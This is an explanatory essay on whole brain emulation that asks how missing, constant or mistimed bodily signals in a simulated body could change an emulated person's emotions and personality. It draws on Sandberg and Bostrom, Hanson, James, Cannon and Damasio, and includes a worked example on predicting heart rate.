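# How missing or altered bodily signals could change the personality of an emulated mind

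## What a brain receives from its body and what an emulation would have to replace

Brain emulation is the idea of copying a particular brain into software. Researchers would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, build a computer model from the scan, and run it. A good enough model would behave essentially as the original brain would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. If somebody did, the result would presumably be an emulated mind, which is a person-like mind that runs on a machine and has the original person's memories and habits.

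*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the technical roadmap whose terms later surveys adopt, distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up something plausible, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

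A brain scan doesn't capture the rest of the body. The original brain was always connected to a heart, a gut, glands, skin and muscles, but the copy has none of these until a programmer supplies a substitute, which could be detailed, rough or incomplete. It is an open question whether a person's character would survive that choice, and the answer depends on exactly what the body sends to the brain.

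### Where brain emulation stands

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a bioscience research organization, reported that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and probably a human one in a few decades. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says no validated working model of any brain exists yet, even of animals with only a few hundred neurons.

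Lack of data has replaced size as the main obstacle to emulating a brain. Dueweke (2025) describes a simulation of an entire mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, the human number, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, that model covered about five minutes of brain time at 1/120th of natural speed, and its makers had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The largest complete wiring map so far, announced in Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* in September 2026, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain.

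Stanford University's planned "digital twin" of the human brain is an AI model that researchers will train on some 14,000 hours of brain imaging from about 100 people (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, The Transmitter, 2026). Such imaging cannot resolve individual neurons, so the twin would be a simulation rather than an emulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions.

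The gap in brain models most relevant to personality is the lack of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "probably crucial" to model all of them, because they affect mood, consciousness, learning and perception. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues find neuromodulation "still largely omitted from models", partly because hundreds of these signals exist and sensors can track only a small fraction of them. The same team's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists the requirements for a minimal brain emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate wiring map, a variety of cell types, and activity at the speed at which neurons fire. The list includes neither neuromodulators nor a body. The full report leaves aside whether an emulation would preserve a personality.

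Some brain models do have bodies. *The embodied brain* (Wang-Chen and Ramdya, 2026) describes such models as a neural controller joined to a "biomechanical hull". The example closest to an emulation is a virtual fruit fly built by Eon Systems and described in the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its brain is a simplified model of about 140,000 neurons that follows the wiring of a real fly. Its body, a model that other researchers had already published, has 87 joints and obeys simulated physics. The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches virtual sugar, its taste neurons activate, the brain model updates, and a few output neurons set the body's speed and direction. The body's movement then changes what its sensors pick up next. The fly walks to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

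However, separate controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs, and the brain model's output only steers them. The company also says that internal state, hormonal changes and learning are largely missing. A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten, but the simulated fly has almost nothing that corresponds to being full.

### The parts of an emulation system

Sandberg and Bostrom divide a complete emulation system into three programs. The brain emulator runs the brain, including its chemistry. It sends movement signals and receives sensory signals, perhaps along with some data about the body, such as its glucose level. The body simulator models the body and its internal state. It turns the movement signals into muscle contractions, or directly into motion, and sends sensory signals back. The environment simulator models the surroundings and updates them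 as the body acts. In a variant, a robot or a biological body replaces the virtual one, and the body simulator only translates between nerve signals and hardware.

The brain and body are hard to separate neatly. Neurons make dopamine and serotonin, so those belong to the brain emulator. Cortisol, thyroid hormone and the sex hormones come mainly from glands elsewhere, so the body simulator would have to produce them. But even the right amount of cortisol would have no effect if the emulated neurons couldn't respond to it. The spinal cord is also hard to place, because it contains circuits that learn. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a copy of the brain alone would lose whatever control of the body its owner's cord had learned. A generic cord might do instead, but the adjustment could take months, with the simulated body more or less paralysed in the meantime.

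Sandberg and Bostrom set two standards for the simulated body. An adequate body gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act, while a convincing one feels nearly or wholly like the original. They apply the same standards to the simulated surroundings. The 3D worlds of computer games might already be adequate for testing, but a convincing world would be hard or impossible to tell from the real one. They expect an adequate body to be enough for early emulations.

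The standards "adequate" and "convincing" don't quite cover personality. "Adequate" refers to performance and "convincing" to what the emulated mind would notice, but much of what the body sends to the brain goes unnoticed. People don't feel, for example, the constant small adjustments that keep their blood pressure steady. A simulated body could feel exactly right on the first day and still supply the wrong level of a hormone whose effects take weeks to appear.

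### Four kinds of bodily influence

Interoception is the brain's sensing of the body's inner state, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and temperature. *The Coding Logic of Interoception* (Wang and Chang, 2023) describes two main routes for these signals, nerves and the bloodstream. An emulation would need these signals, a sleep cycle and the outward senses.

Nerves are the faster of the two inner routes. The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with the heart, the lungs, the stomach and most of the gut, and about 80 per cent of its fibres carry signals towards the brain, according to *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* (Singer and Damasio, 2025). Other fibres go through the spinal cord. According to *Development of interoception*, these include slow fibres from the skin that respond to gentle touch, and their signals end up in the insula, a part of the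 cortex that maps the body's condition. Singer and Damasio assign routine monitoring to the vagus, and pain, temperature and tissue damage to the spinal cord. Wang and Chang accept a similar division as a rule of thumb with many exceptions. The division matters when studying patients, because a broken neck can cut the spinal route and leave the vagus working.

Nerve signals take from milliseconds to about a second. Vagal endings in the oesophagus respond about 6 milliseconds after a stretch. Most vagal fibres lack the insulating sheath that speeds up signals elsewhere in the nervous system, so their signals reach the brain more slowly, but they arrive continuously. The brain also acts on these signals. Nerve endings in the walls of the large arteries detect each change in blood pressure, and when researchers removed the genes for two stretch sensors from the relevant nerve cells in mice,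 the reflex that steadies blood pressure became much weaker.

Chemicals in the blood affect the brain over minutes, days or weeks. A thyroid disorder, for example, may take weeks to alter how a person feels. A barrier keeps most of these chemicals out of most of the brain, but a few small regions are exposed to the bloodstream. One of them, the area postrema, is involved in nausea and vomiting; another, the subfornical organ, responds to salt and helps to produce thirst. In the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ghrelin from an empty stomach activates neurons that drive eating, and leptin from body fat inhibits the same neurons. Some hormones, including cortisol and the sex hormones, can cross the barrier and reach more of the brain.

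A meal affects the brain through both nerves and blood. As food moves through the gut, it stretches one part after another, and nerve endings respond to each stretch. Cells in the gut lining detect sugar and fat and release chemicals onto vagal fibres, which do not touch the food themselves. Some of these cells also release hormones into the blood. The feeling of having eaten depends on many signals that arrive from different places at different times, so a programmer who wanted to reproduce it would have to get their order right as well as their amounts.

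Sleep and the daily cycle run on a scale of hours. Sleep pressure, the need for sleep, builds up while a person is awake and falls during sleep. A clock in the hypothalamus keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours, and light reaching the eyes resets it each day. Both arise largely inside the brain, so a faithful brain emulator ought to copy them. But the clock also acts through the body. Temperature drops at night, cortisol rises towards morning, and the pineal gland releases melatonin in the dark. If an emulation's virtual world never got dark and its virtual body stayed at 37 degrees, the clock would keep running but have no signal to reset it.

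The last kind of influence comes from the outward senses and movement. Exteroception is the sensing of the outside world through sight, hearing, touch, smell and taste, and the brain receives it along with information about where the limbs are and what the muscles are doing. The senses and movement belong together because they form a loop. The brain sends a command, the body moves, the movement changes what the senses pick up, and the next command takes that change into account. Each turn of the loop takes a fraction of a second. Eon Systems concedes that even its 15-millisecond exchange may be too slow for some of a fly's behaviour.

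Much of the loop between sensing and movement may lie outside the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a map that adds a fly's muscles and organs to its wiring diagram. The neurons that drive a given body part mostly get their strongest input from sensors in that same part, and the central brain influences them only weakly. Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who worked on the map, calls earlier maps "kind of a brain in a vat". The new map is based on anatomy, so its predictions about function still need testing, and Wilson leaves open whether human behaviour is controlled in a similar way. If it is, a copy of the brain alone would lack the muscles and much of the circuitry that controls them.

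### Three ways a signal can go wrong

After a dental injection, the brain receives no signals from the numbed lip, and people bite it without noticing. An emulated brain would likewise receive no signals from any organ the programmers had not modelled. But the brain may respond to a missing signal as if the body were in a particular state. Leptin, a hormone released by fat, inhibits the neurons that drive eating, so a body simulator without leptin would remove one restraint on hunger, much as if the body had lost its fat. The nerve endings that register blood pressure fire less as the pressure falls, so if they didn't fire at all, the effect would resemble a collapse in blood pressure.

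A signal can also be stuck at a constant value. This can easily happen when someone sets a sensible default in the body simulator, such as a heart rate of 70 beats a minute. The heart would then keep beating at that rate through sleep, a climb up the stairs and an argument. A quick inspection of the simulator would miss the problem because the reading looks normal at any given moment.

A signal can also vary in a lifelike way but fail to match what the brain has just done. People find it hard to keep talking when a telephone line plays their own voice back half a second late. In an emulation, fear might send the usual command to speed up the heart, but the simulated heart might respond ten seconds later, or respond to a different program altogether. Emulations that ran slower than real time, as Sandberg and Bostrom think early ones might, would have this problem with any robot body, because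 the world would have changed before each command arrived. Adding detail to the signal would not fix the mismatch, so a crude heartbeat that quickened at the right moment could serve the brain better than a recording of a real one.

### Personality, emotion regulation and values

Any of these faults could alter how an emulated mind feels, but it is harder to say when the person has changed. Personality is the lasting pattern of feeling, thinking and acting that distinguishes one person from another. Psychologists describe it in terms of traits, which are lasting tendencies, unlike states, which are passing conditions such as moods. Someone who snaps at colleagues after a bad night is in an irritable state, but someone who has done so for thirty years, rested or not, has an irritable trait. A state that never lifts is difficult to tell from a trait, and this is a particular problem for an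 emulated mind because its bodily signals might be wrong permanently.

Emotion regulation covers the processes by which a person changes which emotions arise, how strong they are and how long they last. People can do this by walking away from a quarrel, deciding that a driver who cut them off probably did not mean to, or breathing slowly. Slow breathing might well stop working for a mind with no simulated lungs.

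Values are what a person cares about and would stand by on reflection, as opposed to passing wants. A dieter who wants cake still values the diet. If an emulation's hunger signal got stuck at a high level, its wants would change within hours, but that alone would not show whether its values had changed. A person's ability to regulate emotions can also fail while their values stay the same. If a father shouts at his children and is ashamed afterwards, he has failed to regulate his anger, but his shame is fairly good evidence that he still cares about the same things.

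## The case that an approximate simulated body is enough

People who defend a simplified body rarely claim that an emulated brain could do without one. *Embodied Brain*, an essay on preserving brains for possible revival, compares the rest of the body to legs. A person needs legs to walk, but artificial ones will do. The essay recounts a friend's question about whether a revived person would "live in an iPod or something". Its answer is generally not, because a brain could hardly work well without a body and surroundings, though they wouldn't have to be the original ones.

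Sandberg and Bostrom list a similar idea, "brain-centeredness", among the assumptions behind brain emulation. Under this assumption, accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body.

### Why the body looks cheap

The body supplies the brain with nutrients, hormones, salt and dissolved gases, and possibly with immune signals. In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that an emulation would need some of this chemistry, but they argue that simulating it would take little computation. Human metabolism involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, and their levels mostly change over a second or longer. A simulator that tracked 2,500 compounds in each of a thousand parts of the body, updating each level once a second, would make 2.5 million updates a second. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a brain model with simplified neurons needs about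 a billion billion operations a second, and that a more detailed one needs ten thousand times as many.

Simulating muscles and bones takes little computation compared with simulating a brain. When *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* came out, an ordinary workstation could already run a moving skeleton with 200 bones. The roadmap estimates that a detailed simulation of all the body's roughly 600 muscles would need a hundred trillion operations a second, a ten-thousandth of its lower estimate for a brain. It concludes that simulating the body is not a major bottleneck.

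The chemistry would be harder to simulate if the simulator had to follow proteins as well as small molecules, since one estimate puts the number of protein interactions in the human body at about 650,000. A speaker at a workshop on the ethics of brain emulation also stressed that biological processes other than the firing of neurons may affect experience over anything from milliseconds to years, according to the speaker's summary posted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025). A hormone level that drifts over a month is easy to compute, but if the simulator makes it drift the wrong way, a week-long test won't reveal the mistake.

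### How long an adequate body would do

Sandberg and Bostrom recommend an adequate body for early emulations, which researchers would presumably run as tests. The most demanding success they examine in detail is an emulation that responds as one particular brain would and keeps most of its memories and skills. They don't mention personality by name, though such an emulation would presumably have much of the original person's. They leave aside whether the emulation would have a mind or be the same person.

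They ask for more if the emulation will run for long. They write that a body and contact with the outside world matter for long-term function, especially in human minds, and cite evidence that people cut off from sensation or movement develop mental deficits within days. Convincing surroundings might be necessary for an emulated person's long-term mental well-being. The person could perhaps adapt to a merely adequate world but would probably find it confining. They also call for modeling every neuromodulator, and not only for long runs.

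A simulated world can be convincing without being exact. People overlook a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they aren't paying attention to it, and a 3 per cent change when they are. The roadmap has no comparable figure for heartbeat or hormones, and errors in those seem more likely to affect mood.

### What a programmer could leave out

In a later interview published by Gizmodo, Sandberg said he would leave out the spleen and saw no need for accurate muscle nutrition or a mechanical model of "every inch of intestine". The article adds individual hairs and growing fingernails to the list. But some shortcuts would make a body harder to use. For example, a body without momentum would probably move too quickly to control.

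Hormones, he said, are easy to compute because they change over seconds to minutes, and researchers can map which neurons have receptors for them. "The headache is figuring out what affects their production." A simulator can store the level of cortisol in the blood as one number, for example, but it also needs a rule for when to raise it, and that rule has to account for the time of day and what the brain has just done.

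Sandberg also thinks that some omissions would change how emotions feel. Butterflies in the stomach alert a nervous person to something that parts of the brain may not yet have registered, so fear would feel different without them. That might sometimes be welcome, but sexual arousal would also feel different without its bodily part, which people would probably want to keep. He suspects that life would feel different too with permanently ideal levels of glucose and oxygen, or without the build-up of adenosine, a chemical that makes people tired. He says nobody can assume that gut microbes are irrelevant, and he suggests that living people experiment with their own before anyone is uploaded.

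He expects new emulations to solve this by spending a great deal of time adjusting their bodies, perhaps with the help of paid consultants. He imagines one restoring a glucose peak after virtual meals because it goes better with simulated alcohol. This could work well for anything a person can notice and compare. It would be less reliable for mood, because a person whose simulated body had made them placid might see nothing that needed adjusting.

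### Hanson's world without hunger

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, treats many of these omissions as comforts. He forecasts a society in which emulated minds, or "ems", do most of the work. The book's *Introduction* describes their virtual surroundings as free of intense hunger, cold, heat, illness and pain. Ems never need to eat, take medicine or have sex, though they may choose to. Their wages barely cover the cost of their hardware, but poverty doesn't make them hungry or exhausted. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says that even spectacular virtual worlds would cost little compared with running the brain.

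He does take care over one property of the body, its speed. An em that thinks a thousand times faster than a human would find an ordinary robot body far too slow, so he gives it one about two millimetres tall.

The missing discomforts could understandably be seen as an improvement. People already take painkillers and heat their houses without thinking that this turns them into somebody else. *Embodied Brain* gives a harder example, a person born with a mild excess of insulin who may become irritable whenever a meal is late because their blood sugar falls too low. Friends might well regard the irritability as part of that person's character, and a new body with an ordinary pancreas could remove it. The essay suggests that most people would probably welcome the change, as they would a drug for the condition, and wouldn't feel that their identity had changed. That may be right, but the person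 would still have lost a lasting tendency, and the essay concedes that the line between a lifelong state and a trait is partly a matter of definition.

Hanson expects ems to be somewhat less neurotic and more agreeable than people today, mainly because employers would copy the most productive people and because most ems would be old in subjective years. He also expects them to be less sexual. Since ems reproduce by copying, he thinks some may have their sexuality suppressed, "as in eunuchs", which would deliberately change the body's influence on the mind. Otherwise he describes ems as "psychologically human". A critic at Econlib (2016) complained that the whole analysis tacitly assumes this. The critic was thinking of the philosophy of mind, but the complaint also holds for bodies, because Hanson applies findings about people who get hungry and tired to minds that don't.

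What the simulator must do also depends on how much hunger Hanson wants to remove. The introduction rules out only intense hunger, but a passage quoted in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes ems that "never experience hunger, disease, or intense pain". Mild hunger could rise and fall with virtual meals as usual. To remove hunger entirely, the simulator would have to keep sending the signals of a well-fed body, since leaving out leptin could make an em hungrier, or the brain itself would have to be altered. Hanson assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for more than "a limited set of tweaks", though he imagines that a thousand useful ones might eventually exist.

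He also suggests that instead of treating a depressed or lovesick em, somebody could go back to a version saved before the trouble started. This might work for lovesickness, but if a fault in the body simulator had caused the depression, the restored version would presumably become depressed too.

### The argument, premise by premise

These writers' reasons can be put together as an argument with three premises:

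1. The rest of the body affects the mind only through signals that reach the brain.
2. Programmers can find out what those signals are and simulate them.
3. The brain tolerates small errors in the signals or learns to work around them.

If all three are true, an approximate body would leave a person's character more or less as it was.

In his blog post *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson defends the idea that only signals matter. The physicist Richard Jones had argued that nobody designed the brain, so it has no clean layer of information separate from its physical workings, and that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. Hanson replies that evolution designs things too, and that anything that processes signals will work badly unless it shields them from whatever else is going on inside it. He concludes that engineers need to copy only the important signals and what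 each part does with them, and points to the 200,000 people who already had artificial ears.

The ear is a favourable case because it sends its signals along one nerve. A hormone is also a signal, but it can reach many parts of the brain at once and change how neurons there respond to other signals. Correcting the hormone level later might not undo what it had already done to the brain. Hormone disorders provide evidence on whether such effects last. Sleep loss tests the premise differently, because the need for sleep arises largely inside the brain and even a perfect simulated body might not remove it.

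The claim that programmers can simulate the signals has the least direct evidence, since nobody has tried it with a human brain. Commenters discussed it in *Cryonics and the importance of body to cognition*, a forum thread about freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. One dismissed the need to emulate the senses, muscles and hormones as "haggling over the price", because anyone who could emulate the cortex would probably have solved the rest long before. Another thought the body would be orders of magnitude easier to simulate than the brain.

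This is a good reply to the claim that emulation is impossible because a mind needs a body. But it assumes that somebody will commit the resources to simulate one, and a brain model may arrive before an adequate body does. Eon Systems' virtual fly, for example, already has a brain model but still lacks most of its internal state. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Dourado predicts that emulated minds would go insane because designers would overlook perhaps thousands of factors for every one they controlled. The closest tests in living people are partial replacements, such as medication for a failed thyroid gland or a virtual-reality headset that replaces real-world sights and sounds.

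There is much more evidence that people can tolerate errors. *Embodied Brain* notes that patients receive new hearts, lungs, livers and kidneys without any clear effect on their personality or long-term memories. Surgeons can redirect a healthy nerve to do the work of a damaged one, and the brain adapts. People whose thyroid fails may become depressed or forgetful, but medication generally makes them feel like themselves again. *Embodied Brain* concludes that other organs influence a person's states, while only the brain holds their traits. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly note that people with spinal injuries don't lose their personal identity. That is true, but it doesn't show that their personality is unchanged, because a person could keep their identity after an injury and still be harder to frighten than before.

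The essay acknowledges gaps in this evidence. Patients usually lose or replace one part at a time, and there is no real case in which all the brain's inputs changed at once. The evidence also relies heavily on patients saying they feel like the same person, which most people have reasons to want to believe. The essay admits to relying mainly on a strong prior belief, drawn from basic neuroscience, that the brain is what matters.

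Spinal injury, autonomic failure and locked-in syndrome disrupt different signals between brain and body, so they help show how much error in these signals a person can tolerate. Sensory deprivation shows what happens when the outward senses receive too little input. People who spend long periods in virtual reality receive artificial sights and sounds, but their own hearts and glands keep working.

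How accurate a simulated body must be depends partly on how much bodies contribute to the differences between people. A commenter in the cryonics discussion called this the key practical question and suspected that bodies contribute little, in which case a standard simulated body would do for everybody. The commenter doubted they would even notice if someone replaced their memories of living in their own body with a standard set for a man of average health. Another participant disagreed, arguing that hormones matter to character and that a map of the brain's wiring doesn't record them. That participant expected a new body to change a person's character a lot, even if memory and knowledge stayed much the same.

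## The case that a different body makes a different mind

The claim that a new body would change a person has a strong version and a moderate one. The strong version is that bodily feeling is part of what an emotion is, so a mind that felt nothing from a body would have no human emotions. The moderate version is that bodily signals affect how strong emotions are and how long they last. For example, someone whose fear always faded a little too soon would eventually behave like a bolder person.

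The moderate claim is a problem for more emulation designs than the strong claim, because even a slightly wrong body could shift someone's temperament. The strong claim rules out only an emulation that gets no bodily signals. If a simulated heart sent the brain the same signals as a real one, the brain would have the same thing to feel.

### Emotion as the feeling of bodily change

The strong claim goes back to the psychologist William James and his paper *What is an Emotion?* (1884). In James's account, the sight of a bear sets off changes in a person's muscles, heart, lungs and skin. Nerves signal these changes to the brain, and the feeling of them is the fear. This reverses the common-sense order, in which the person meets the bear, feels frightened and then runs.

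James supported this mainly with a thought experiment. He imagined a person in a rage without the flushed face, the clenched teeth or the urge to hit something, and thought that only a cool judgment that somebody deserved punishment would be left. "A purely disembodied human emotion is a nonentity," he wrote. He restricted the claim to emotions with an obvious bodily side, such as fear and anger. He allowed that the pleasure of solving a problem might arise in the brain alone, though he found such pleasures dry without a bodily response.

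James's bodiless person could still see a bear and judge it best to run, or hear an insult and think it right to hit back. If James was right, an emulation without bodily feeling might keep its values as judgments but feel no emotion about them.

The Danish physician Carl Lange published a similar theory in 1885, based only on changes in the circulation. The best-known attack on both men came from the physiologist Walter Cannon. Cannon (1927), in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, raised five objections. One rested on experiments in which animals went on behaving emotionally after surgeons had cut nerves between their brains and their organs. The other four were about how the organs work:

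- **The changes are too alike.** The heart speeds up and blood sugar rises in both fear and rage. Much the same happens in a fever or in the cold, yet nobody mistakes a chill for fury.
- **The organs are too insensitive.** People don't feel their stomachs churn during digestion. Cannon also noted that some nerves to the organs contain only a tenth as many sensory fibres as outgoing ones.
- **The organs are too slow.** The smooth muscle in their walls takes roughly a quarter of a second to almost a second to start contracting, and some glands take several seconds or even minutes. People can react emotionally to a picture within 0.8 seconds.
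- **Producing the changes doesn't produce the emotion.** The physician Gregorio Marañón injected people with adrenaline, which made their hearts pound and their hands tremble. Some said they felt "as if afraid" but remained calm.

The objection about insensitivity looks weak now, since most fibres in the vagus nerve carry signals towards the brain, and a signal can affect people who never notice it. The organs' slowness is a reason to doubt that they cause a sudden fright, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they influence a mood that lasts all afternoon. The objection about sameness has held up better. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, accepts that bodily measurements can roughly distinguish anger from fear, but says they cannot make much finer distinctions.

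The adrenaline results give the moderate claim some support. A few of Marañón's subjects developed a real emotion, usually sorrow, though some did so only after he had talked with them about their sick children or dead parents. Cannon concluded that adrenaline could strengthen an existing mood. Rolls draws a similar lesson from later injection experiments, in which the situation determined which emotion people felt and the hormone changed its strength. Weisfeld and Goetz (2013), in *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, side with Cannon but consider those later experiments full of methodological problems.

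Cannon's own theory placed the source of emotion in and around the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. In his view, neurons there send signals down to the body and up to the cortex at about the same time, so the feeling and the pounding heart arrive together without one causing the other. If that is broadly right, a faithful brain emulation would include the source of emotion, and a poor simulated body might weaken or distort the emotions but wouldn't abolish them.

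### Somatic markers

James thought that a person without bodily feeling could still judge well. The neurologist Antonio Damasio came to doubt this because of his patients. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a man whose memory, language and logic were intact after a brain disease, but who could barely feel emotion and made one bad decision after another.

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. Suppose a choice turns out badly and leaves somebody with a sinking stomach. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, helps to store the link between that kind of choice and that bodily state. When the person next considers something similar, the brain brings the state back, and the unpleasant feeling acts as an alarm. The person may not be aware of this process, which quickly rules out the worst options and leaves fewer for ordinary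 reasoning to compare. Damasio adds that the brain can sometimes bypass the body with an "as if" loop, which imitates the bodily state internally.

Pleasant markers work the same way. Damasio imagines the owner of a failing business who accepts less pay and longer hours because the thought of recovery feels good. He thinks willpower, which he regards as the ability to choose based on long-term results, depends on feelings like this one. If he is right, a faulty simulated body could leave an emulation caring about the same things but less able to act on them. An emulated father might still think he should give up his weekend for his daughter, but the thought would no longer move him to do it.

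Much of the evidence for somatic markers comes from the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay 100 per card but cost 1,250 in penalties over ten cards, for a net loss of 250. The other two pay only 50 per card but cost 250 in penalties over ten cards, for a net gain of 250. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* recounts that in the original studies, healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex preferred the losing decks throughout. Researchers also measured sweating through the skin's electrical conductance. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* reports that the patients responded to wins and losses but didn't develop the response before a choice that helps to tell good decks from bad.

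The link between sweating and good choices is modest. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, pooled 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and success at the game, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences between players. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports no support for the hypothesis when the payoffs changed during the game. It also describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which people played well even though their sweating didn't differ between the decks.

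Players may not need a gut feeling. Rolls cites work by Maia and McClelland, who questioned players more carefully and found that they knew at least as much about the decks as their choices implied. According to the review *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, Damasio's defenders reply that no criticism so far is fatal and that other kinds of evidence support him. They add that a marker can be conscious and needn't replace reasoning.

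The gambling results are also hard to apply to emulations because the patients had damaged brains in ordinary bodies, whereas an emulation might have a faithful copy of a healthy brain and a crude body. People whose autonomic nerves have failed are a closer match, and Rolls notes that they aren't impaired at the game.

Rolls also thinks that sending the signal through the body would be poor engineering, because once a brain has worked out that something is bad, changing the body and measuring the change before acting would be slow and error-prone. He reports that by 2000 Damasio was describing a weaker version, in which the bodily response reflects only how intense an emotion is and gives the decision a general jolt. A body simulator could probably reproduce that, since it would only need to get the jolt's strength and timing right.

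### Damasio's brain in a vat

Philosophers have long imagined a brain kept alive in a vat while a machine stimulates its nerves exactly as a body would. Cosmelli and Thompson (2010), in *Embodiment or Envatment?*, complain that people who tell this story rarely work out what it would require. Damasio considered this case in *Descartes' Error* and thought that a brain cut off from any body wouldn't have a normal mind, because it couldn't set off changes in the body and then register them. He regards that cycle as the basis of the sense of being alive.

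He then considered a vat that supplied realistic bodily signals, and he conceded that the brain "might indeed have some mind under those conditions". But he said that such a vat would be a "body surrogate", which would confirm that a normal mind needs bodily signals. He also doubted that the signals could match the variety of states a real body goes through as the brain reacts to events.

Damasio's body surrogate is roughly what Sandberg and Bostrom call a body simulator. He therefore agrees with them that a brain needs something to stand in for the body, and disagrees mostly about how well anyone could build it. He worries that the simulated body might not respond correctly to what the brain had just thought, which could happen even if body chemistry takes as little computation as they estimate.

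Damasio has since extended his view from normal minds to consciousness in general. In *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (Nautilus, 2026), he argues that consciousness comes from feelings of the body's condition, which depend on the brainstem. He thinks a robot with a vulnerable body might become conscious, though not in the way people are, because it wouldn't get hungry or thirsty, or grow and decline over its life. An emulated mind would at least begin with a copy of a human brainstem and memories of hunger, but its programmers would decide whether it could get hungry again.

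### How a brain might predict its own heartbeat

A more recent account explains why different faults in a simulated body could have different effects. Its best-known advocates, the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, propose that the brain constantly predicts the body's condition and uses incoming signals to correct the prediction. A person's feelings depend on the resulting best guess. In Barrett's version, the brain also uses past experience to interpret that guess, so the same racing heart can be part of fear on a dark road and part of excitement at the start of a race.

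This avoids two of Cannon's objections. The slowness of the organs matters less if the brain has already predicted what they will do, and similar bodily changes can be part of different emotions if the brain interprets them in context.

The standard way to combine a prediction with a signal is to weight each by its reliability:

estimate = (prediction × its reliability + signal × its reliability) ÷ (sum of the two reliabilities)

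Reliability here means one divided by the variance, which measures how widely a quantity scatters. If the errors in the prediction and the signal are independent and follow a bell curve, weighting each by its reliability gives the most accurate estimate on average.

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. An emulated woman sees a dog run at her. Her brain predicts a heart rate of 100 beats a minute, and the prediction has a reliability of 1. Her simulated heart actually speeds up to 108, and her brain gives its signal a reliability of 3. The estimate is (100 × 1 + 108 × 3) ÷ 4, or 106. Faults in the simulated heart would change the result as follows:

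| Heart signal | Value received | Reliability given to it | Estimated heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 108 | 3 | 106 |
| Missing, and the brain ignores the silence | none | 0 | 100 |
| Missing, and the brain treats silence as a stopped heart | 0 | 3 | 25 |
| Stuck at a resting rate | 70 | 3 | 77.5 |
| Noisy, and the brain still trusts it | 88 to 128 | 3 | 91 to 121 |
| Noisy, and the brain has learned to distrust it | 88 to 128 | 0.25 | about 98 to 106 |

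If an emulated woman's heartbeat signal were stuck at a calm rate, she would feel fear less strongly. Her brain would expect a pounding heart, but a signal it trusts would keep indicating a calm one. The same would happen when she fell in love or lost her temper, so her friends might find her oddly placid. Her brain might trust the signal even more because it never varies.

If a signal were missing, she would feel whatever she expected to feel. This would make little difference while her predictions were accurate. But if she kept expecting a racing heart after the dog had gone, no signal would correct her, and a naturally anxious person might have trouble calming down. The outcome would be very different if her brain took the missing signal as evidence that her heart had stopped. Which of these would happen depends on how the brain treats the loss of a signal that has never been absent before,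 and the formula doesn't specify that.

A noisy signal would be unsettling at first, since her heart would seem to lurch for no reason. If her brain then learned to discount the signal, she would end up much like someone with no signal. A short test might therefore show only the initial unease and miss this lasting effect.

A real brain combines many signals, and an estimated heart rate isn't an emotion. The reliabilities are also hard to measure independently, and a researcher who can choose them after an experiment can explain almost any result. Still, if the account is roughly right, fixing the heart signal at a sensible value could blunt emotions more than omitting it.

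### Would emulations go insane?

In his post, Dourado predicts that emulated minds would go insane, and he bases this on evolution rather than on a theory of emotion. Human minds are adapted to Paleolithic life, and he thinks that modern food and desk work already make many people ill. He says that 15 per cent of people in developed countries are severely depressed. Becoming software would be a much larger change than moving from a savannah to an office, so he expects much worse results. Designers could imitate a Paleolithic diet and the effects of sunlight and exercise, but they would miss perhaps thousands of other factors. He accepts that copying a mind may be feasible, but he thinks the copy would go mad and doubts that later attempts would fare much better.

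The number of overlooked factors doesn't show that an emulation would be harmed. Many would make no difference to the brain, and others, such as the absence of back pain, might be an improvement. Thousands of unknown differences are a good reason to be uncertain about how an emulation would feel, but concluding that it would "almost certainly go insane" also requires assuming that unplanned changes to a brain's inputs usually do damage.

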